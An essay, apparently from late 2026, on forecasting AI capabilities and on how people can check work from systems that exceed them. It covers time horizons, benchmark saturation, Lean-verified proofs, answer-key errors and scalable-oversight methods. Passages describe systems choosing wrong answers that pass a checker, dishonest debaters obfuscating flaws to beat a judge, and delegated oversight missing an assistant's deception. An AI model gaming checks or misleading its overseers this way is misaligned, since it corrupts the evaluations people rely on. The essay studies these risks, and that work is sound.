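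The horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. But the estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. METR's doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. If an agent's horizon is ten hours today, the first rate gives about 170 hours in a year and the second about 36.

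The line also depends on what the models have to do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under that condition, GPT-5.5 and similar models had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, which has doubled about every year since 2019. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting levels. It also found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it.

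Even within METR's own tasks, the horizon is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method resembles the Elo formula, with tests in place of opponents. Each model has an ability C, each test has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

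1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can then appear on one scale, as long as other models connect them.

This line has been close to straight. Epoch put GPT-5 at 150 points in August 2025 and estimated recent growth at about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167. This forecast is partly hindsight, because Epoch estimated the rate from data that ran to December 2025. It also wouldn't have helped much in predicting what Astra could do. As with the cellular automata, leaving out detail makes the system easier to predict, but here users want to know much of what is left out.

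### Matching a model to a task

A more detailed method compares the demands of a task with the abilities of a model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, applied it to 15 language models. It works like this:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each question and rates its demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
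2. The model under study answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate at every level, using only questions whose other demands are no higher.
3. They fit a falling curve to these points. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. For a new question, a forecaster gets the ratings from GPT-4o and compares them with the model's abilities.

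In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small open model from DeepSeek. Its abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the set right. The harder half of a set of olympiad problems has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% of those right. Both sets supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so someone who knew only one score would have badly misjudged the other.

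To make exact forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical program on the ratings. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, on average. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task the program had not seen, and to 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A forecaster who knew only the model's average score would get 50%, because they would give every question the same chance of success.

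Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. This seems overstated, because the paper's 88% figure for GPT-4o measures how well the program ranks questions and comes from familiar kinds of task. On new kinds of task, the figure was 85%.

The method works less well for the strongest models on new benchmarks. Models trained to reason step by step lost 5 to 11 points there, while the others lost 1 to 6. Zhou and colleagues explain that the collection has too few extremely hard questions, so the best models still succeed fairly often at the top level and the program gets too few examples of their failures.

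People also had trouble rating the hardest questions. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand to check GPT-4o's ratings, and they disagreed at first, partly because some questions were beyond their expertise. This gives some support to the claim that only an equal can predict a system, since people who could not answer a question sometimes could not tell how hard it was. After discussing their differences, the researchers settled on ratings that agreed well with GPT-4o's.

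A profile also has to come from a model that exists. Forecasting a later model would require extrapolating each ability, and the abilities don't all grow for the same reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved clearly in models that reason step by step, even small ones. A forecast based only on size would have missed that improvement.

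### How the forecasts turned out

For most of AI's history, forecasters named dates and had few measurements to go on. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking. Experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time it was made. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that explicit models do better than expert judgement. One of its examples is Moore's law, which extends a trend in computing without explaining it.

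Recent forecasts are narrower, so people can score them. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the Institute's panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines these results with those from the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

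| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming) in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
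| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) by mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 88% (a survey of forecasters) | 81% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion |

The forecast in the first row appears to be the worst, though luck may explain part of the error. In late 2025, the Institute's experts did not expect scores to reach 33% until the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was well below 33% could have solved five by luck. Todd gives a higher figure for this benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast was probably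 too low even allowing for luck.

Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning that it had kept pace. Overall they put 2025 at about 65%, and in July 2026 they wrote that newer data suggested "more like 75%". The result depends on their choice of method. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got 75% for 2025. Their original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model had implied. They also graded their own forecasts, though they published every prediction and result.

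Overall, *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast and the expert panel predicted progress that was too slow, both by enough to matter for planning. But *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue, and surveyed forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, though defective tests in that benchmark also lower scores by rejecting some correct repairs.

Famous forecasts, by contrast, make AI look overhyped. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site tracks the most publicized predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters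 in general. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

### Why the forecasters were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread percentages. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

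FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, shows how much the second mistake can matter. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. If the odds of success had grown by the same factor every month, that factor would have been about 1.6, and the score would have reached 12% after two months and 59% after seven. In that case, a forecaster who extended the rise from 5% to 12% in a straight line would have predicted 54% for September 2026, while one who assumed that the odds would keep growing by the same factor would have been right. The real scores did not rise this evenly, and a forecaster in 2025 could not have been sure they would rise at all.

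Neither of Todd's mistakes came from a lack of mathematical ability. He reports that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate, though he presumably still couldn't solve FrontierMath problems. The error on SWE-bench Verified is also hard to attribute to a lack of intelligence, since its tasks come from ordinary software work that professional programmers can do.

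The least accurate forecast fits the claim better. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, but Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

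The survey's respondents did badly at forecasting an ability that few of them had. But they also had no trend to extrapolate, because no AI had solved any problem of this kind. The survey doesn't show whether the better mathematicians among them came closer, so their poor forecasts could be due to the lack of a trend, the lack of mathematical ability, or both.

People have forecast near-term scores on many tasks they could not do themselves, sometimes closely but often with errors of a year or more. This refutes the strong claim that people can learn nothing about how capable a system is without matching it, but it doesn't justify much confidence in any one forecast. Forecasters also did well on slower-moving questions. Most expected no large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now, and Todd says there have been none.

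### Where the tests run out

Forecasters need new results to check their trend lines against, but several tests no longer provide them. METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added this warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If an agent completes nearly every task, its score shows only a lower bound on its ability, just as AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui did.

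METR could add longer tasks, but it would need human completion times for many of them, and a single 160-hour task takes a specialist a month of full-time work. The time horizon measures task length in human working hours, so it can't be applied to problems that no human has ever solved.

AI models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months, with scores rising from 5% to 97.6%. The first and last scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected errors in the collection in June 2026 and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, but the rise is too large for those changes to explain. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The tier can't be used to measure whether a later model is twice as good as Astra or a thousand times as good.

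Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to have no top, so that researchers could add levels 6, 7 and 8 as models improve. But they define the levels by human performance. Roughly, a question is at level n if it would take a group of 10ⁿ people to be confident that at least one of them could answer it. That means 100,000 people for level 5 and ten billion for level 10, which is more than the world's population. Levels above about that point would need a new definition.

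### Yardsticks that need no human equal

Contests between systems avoid this problem, as the ratings of chess programs show. In principle, contests can distinguish systems as long as one wins more often. But they measure only differences between systems, so a hospital can't use a rating to predict whether a program will find a better drug. A program can also have a serious weakness that its rating doesn't reflect, as KataGo did. Contests also need a clear way to win, which most useful work lacks.

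Cost and speed are easier to measure. Two systems that both score 100% on a test may differ a hundredfold in how long they take or how much electricity they use. These measurements would still be meaningful for systems far above human ability, but they don't show whether the faster system can do anything new. A model that solved all of FrontierMath in a second would be an example of Vinge's weak superhumanity, but it might not be able to solve problems that slower models can't.

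To test for new abilities, testers can use unsolved problems whose solutions people can check without an answer key. A company could agree in advance that any program that finds a faster chip design, or any proof that a proof-checking program accepts, counts as a success. Such a result would show that a system can do something no person has done.

Open problems are a poor measure of ability, though, because mathematicians can't say whether one famous conjecture is slightly or enormously harder than another until someone has proved both. A problem may have stayed open because it is difficult, or because few people have tried to solve it. Forecasters also learn little when a model fails to prove a conjecture, because the conjecture may be false or impossible to prove. A long list of problems would help. If models solved a tenth of it one year and a third the next, forecasters would have a trend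 again, without knowing how hard any single problem was.

Future events can serve the same purpose. A system states the probability of an election result or a price change, and a proper scoring rule grades the forecast once the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions of this kind. Chance limits the score on this test too, but nobody knows where the limit is for elections.

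### Whether any trend can show a final ceiling

Predicting how far machine intelligence will eventually go is different from predicting next year's score. Many people expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. METR did not fit one to its time horizons because it had seen no sign of slowing. It explains that when the data cover only the left side of such a curve, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", the levels at which the curve flattens.

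The early part of an S-curve gives little indication of where it will level off. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months at first. The table gives the horizon in hours on two such curves, one that levels off at 1,000 hours and another that levels off at a million.

| Time from now | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.9 | 8.0 |
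| 2 years | 60 | 64 |
| 3 years | 339 | 512 |

After two years the curves differ by about 6%. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake, which changed some recent values by up to 20%, so its measurements could not have distinguished these curves. The curves separate clearly only in the third year, when the lower one is already a third of the way to its ceiling. A forecaster who relies on the trend will therefore learn of a ceiling shortly before the systems reach it.

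A forecaster can do somewhat better by asking what causes the growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect developers' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's final stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. However, this is a forecast of when progress will slow, and slower progress can still produce large gains in ability.

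The scaling law is the only method here that contains a limit, the constant E, and its value is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, but when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed their data in 2024, they got about 1.82. More importantly, E is the least possible error in predicting text, and we can't infer from it which problems a model with that error could solve. Developers now also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which does not limit them to imitating human writing.

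So the evidence that refutes the claim for next year's models doesn't support a forecast of the final ceiling. The claim's own remedy, for people to become as intelligent as the best machine of their day, wouldn't help with the ceiling either. They would know what a mind at that level can do, because they could do it themselves, but not how much further a better one could go. People have had human-level intelligence throughout their history, and they still don't know where human achievement will end.

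## Whether answers can be checked by those who could not find them

People can use unsolved problems to learn what a system that exceeds human ability can do, but only if they can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Otherwise, a brilliant system and one that merely produces convincing answers may look the same to them.

### Problems with easy checks

Multiplying the primes 6,841 and 7,919 by hand takes a minute or two and gives 54,173,879. Someone who sees only the product and tries each prime in turn needs 881 divisions to find a factor. Anyone can then check the two factors with one multiplication. A number splits into primes in only one way, so no other answer is possible.

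The gap between checking factors and finding them grows with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. A person who can't factor large numbers could therefore still measure a machine that can, by giving it longer and longer numbers until it began to fail. She could even use numbers whose factors nobody knew.

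Computer scientists call the class of problems with easy checks NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In symbols,

the answer to x is yes ⇔ there is a w with |w| ≤ p(|x|) and V(x, w) = 1,

where w is the proof, V is a checking program that runs in polynomial time, and the polynomial p stops the proof from being vastly longer than the question. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and 7,000?" belongs to NP, because the factor itself is the proof. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, mentions sudoku, which can take a long time to solve. To check a finished grid, one only has to look at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick method of solution, though nobody has proved it.

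Checking that a problem has no solution can be harder than checking a solution. A completed grid proves that a sudoku can be solved, but nobody knows an equally short kind of proof for every large unsolvable sudoku. In an interactive proof, a weak checker overcomes this kind of difficulty by questioning a much stronger prover, which may give false answers.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checker can't tell whether this is true. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A strong enough prover can always answer correctly if the networks are different, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. If she repeats this for 20 rounds, a lying prover would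 get every answer right only about once in a million attempts.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify, in this way, any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the search takes. The checker may end up almost certain that the answer is right without understanding why. This is strong evidence that a less capable mind can judge the work of a more capable one, but it covers only questions that people can put in exact mathematical form. Some researchers hope that debates between AIs could similarly help people check answers to ordinary questions.

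### Why other checks are harder

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than finding one. People who think it is tend to have problems like factoring in mind, which belong to NP, a class that contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. In his counterexample, anyone can write a program that stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Checking is harder here because the checker has to handle any program she is given, while the writer can choose one she understands.

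Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answers that the checker can reject an answer she can't verify. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is barely taller, she can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it precisely. She can likewise reject a program if she can't tell whether it stops. Christiano thinks that evaluating research is easier than doing it, as people who have both reviewed and written papers can confirm.

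His answer works if the checker can see that something is doubtful, but a flaw in a long argument can be anywhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a reviewer who examines 50 steps at random will miss it 95% of the time, and those 50 steps will give her no reason to look further. Wentworth gives the example of someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app and receives a large amount of code. Tools can prove that code is free of security holes, but he thinks that telling such a tool exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing the code.

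A check is less reliable when the answer has been selected to pass it. Suppose a checker catches 99% of wrong answers. A system that submits one wrong answer at random has a 1% chance of getting it through. If the system can work out how the checker would judge 500 different wrong answers and submit whichever does best, its chance rises to more than 99%. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because a developer who trains it by rewarding answers that pass the check also selects for wrong answers that pass.

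Some answers also take years to test. A city can inspect the plans for a flood barrier today, but the flood it is meant to stop may not come for decades.

Wentworth also points to household goods such as refrigerators, which he thinks have many flaws that buyers never notice. One critic replied that this matters only if making a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaws. The critic is right that noticing the flaws is easier, but it can still be too hard for people to do reliably. The verification gap is the distance between what a system can produce and what people can reliably check, and it depends on how hard checking is, regardless of how hard making is.

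### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores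 y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People have to check the other proofs by reading them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

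The answers can be very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

OpenAI's own checking seems to have fallen behind too. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. But according to Fakti.bg, a company representative said that about half of the October results were released without full verification.

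Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If each family settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of those it tried. Without a list of the failures, people outside the company can't tell what kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem almost certainly follows from the axioms. But that theorem may not be the one people wanted, and a person has to check that it is. Suppose someone translates Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, into Lean and forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of 1 and another number.

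A much larger proof shows how well people can guard against this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. He released a short note and 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper. Reading the code at one line a second, day and night, would take about 197 days.

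The community around Lean certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers also accepted the proof, including some that outside contributors had written in different programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

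So people established that an answer was right even though none of them had found it and no one could have read it all. They had to judge only the statement and the checking programs. Alpöge himself wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. But this worked because experts had agreed on an exact statement in advance, and Mathlib has no such statement for a task like designing a safe reactor.

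A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true claim, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

The argument incorrectly factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, but this did not confirm the original argument.

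Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In one step, the paper bounds one function using four extra derivatives of another. The matching Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to trust the paper's explanation of it.

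People may have to use results before they understand them. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical complications from his work. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had finished checking it. Outsiders can't begin to check another OpenAI proof, which is 1,147 pages long and concerns the theory behind particle physics. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

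### Errors in the answer key

Most tests of AI use problems with known answers, but somebody still has to make sure those answers are right. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had gone through the problems, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

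Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose an answer key is right for 90% of questions, the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and two wrong answers never match. If the model is right half the time, the key is wrong in about 18% of the cases where they disagree. If the model is right 99% of the time, the key is wrong in about 92% of them. Most of the mistakes that testers attributed to the model would then be errors in the key.

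Programming tests can be wrong in the other direction too. In SWE-bench Pro, a model adds a feature to an existing program, and hidden tests check whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended this benchmark as a replacement for an older one. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249.

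Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject good work. Others check too little and let incomplete work through. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the tasks it passed were broken. It may have benefited from lenient tests, or it may have already known the missing details. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, found that some tests require the exact class names of the original code, which a model could supply from memory.

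### More work than anyone can check

People can also fall behind on work they are able to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, they had roughly reached that target, and about 90% of the changes were labeled as written by AI.

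The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. At least one person reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and an automated reviewer examined about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from about 39%.

The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But nobody undoes a change because of a security hole they haven't noticed, so the figures can't show whether the missing reviews would have found something. The figures also come from a single, unusually enthusiastic company.

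The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, by a median of about eight percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

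### Catching contradictions

When nobody knows the right answer, people can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this on tasks where correctness is hard to judge. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, though a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

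A contradiction between two estimates also shows the minimum size of the error. Suppose a chess engine estimates White's chances at 70% in one position and 40% in an equivalent one. The true figure is the same for both, so at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 points or more. A person can work this out without being good at chess.

In 2024 Paleka and other colleagues developed the idea into a score for forecasting models. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader could charge it 60 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if the candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Models whose forecasts allowed less of this profit also tended to prove more accurate, so consistency is useful evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that nobody can grade yet.

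Consistency is weaker evidence than a correct answer. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is consistent but wrong. A forecaster who gives both players a 50% chance in every tennis match is also consistent, but her forecasts don't help anyone predict who will win. Developers who train a system to be consistent might get one that makes the same mistake every time, which consistency checks would not detect.

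## Evaluation with AI help, or by AI alone

A weak chess player can't tell a grandmaster's best move from a plausible mistake, but with the chess engine Stockfish she can grade every move of a world championship game. If people can do the same in other fields, they can judge a system without matching its ability. In assisted evaluation, a person judges a system's work with the help of AI. In delegated evaluation, an AI judges it on the person's behalf. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that would let people keep supervising systems that outperform them.

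The chess player's helper is stronger than the player she is grading. People judging the most advanced AI usually lack such a helper. When no stronger system exists, the help has to come from weaker systems, copies of the system itself, or a rival of about equal strength.

### Ways to borrow ability

Amplification splits a hard question into parts. Suppose someone has to judge whether a two-page summary of a 1,000-page inquiry is accurate. She can split the inquiry among ten assistants, and each of them can split their 100 pages among ten more, so nobody has to read more than ten pages of it. Developers then train a model to give the group's answer in one step, and they use copies of that model as the assistants for harder questions. Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed this method in 2018.

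Delegating parts of a task works only if the parts still contain what the question was about. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegation helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The answers about the parts covered the topic of a conversation but left out whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, ten inspectors who each check one payment could miss a fraud made up of ten innocent-looking payments.

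Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI helpers in stages to help people rate other systems' work. A reward model is a program that learns from people's ratings how to score a system's work, and developers use its scores to train the system. If people can't rate a bridge design, they can first train one helper to check load calculations and another to find similar bridges that failed, since they can rate that work themselves. They then use these helpers to rate whole designs, and a reward model learns from those ratings. The design system trained with that reward model might later help people rate plans for a railway.

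A third method, weak-to-strong training, is designed for supervisors who make mistakes. A strong model is trained on a weak model's labels, many of them wrong, and researchers hope it will learn the intended task without copying the errors. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a superhuman system. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

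Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran a similar test with small open models, using 12 pairs and 15 tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy on average. Their supervisors, which were smaller but had already trained on the task, got 79.2%. After learning from the supervisors' labels, the strong models got 82.5%, so the pupils had overtaken their teachers. With correct labels they would have reached 86.3%. The usual measure of success is

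(82.5 − 79.2)/(86.3 − 79.2) ≈ 0.46,

which means that flawed labels produced nearly half of the improvement over the supervisor that perfect ones would have. But the researchers could calculate this only because they had the correct labels. People teaching a superhuman system wouldn't have them, and might not know whether they had recovered 46% of its ability or 4%.

Simpler help can work too. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic let people question an unreliable language model before answering exam questions outside their expertise, or questions about texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than people without its help. So a helper doesn't have to be trustworthy to be useful, though nothing in this experiment rewarded the model for misleading people.

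### A debate about a piece of code

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally able AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One AI writes a long, complicated change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then picks one step, where the function calls library code, and claims that this code doesn't do what the first AI thinks. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one.

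The human judge can settle this by looking up the version number. She doesn't have to read the change or understand the function.

Debate can also expose a flaw that random spot checks can easily miss. If a 1,000-step argument has one faulty step, and an opponent who knows where it is can narrow the dispute to a tenth of the remaining steps in each round, the judge reaches the faulty step in three rounds. Irving and his colleagues proved that, in an idealised model, a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder problems this way than she could alone. Debate resembles an interactive proof, except that a second strong party does much of the questioning.

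However, the opponent may know the argument has a flaw but be unable to find it. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can say which one is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it appeared unplanned when people first tried such debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with this. In their version, the debate goes as follows:

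1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice chooses a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

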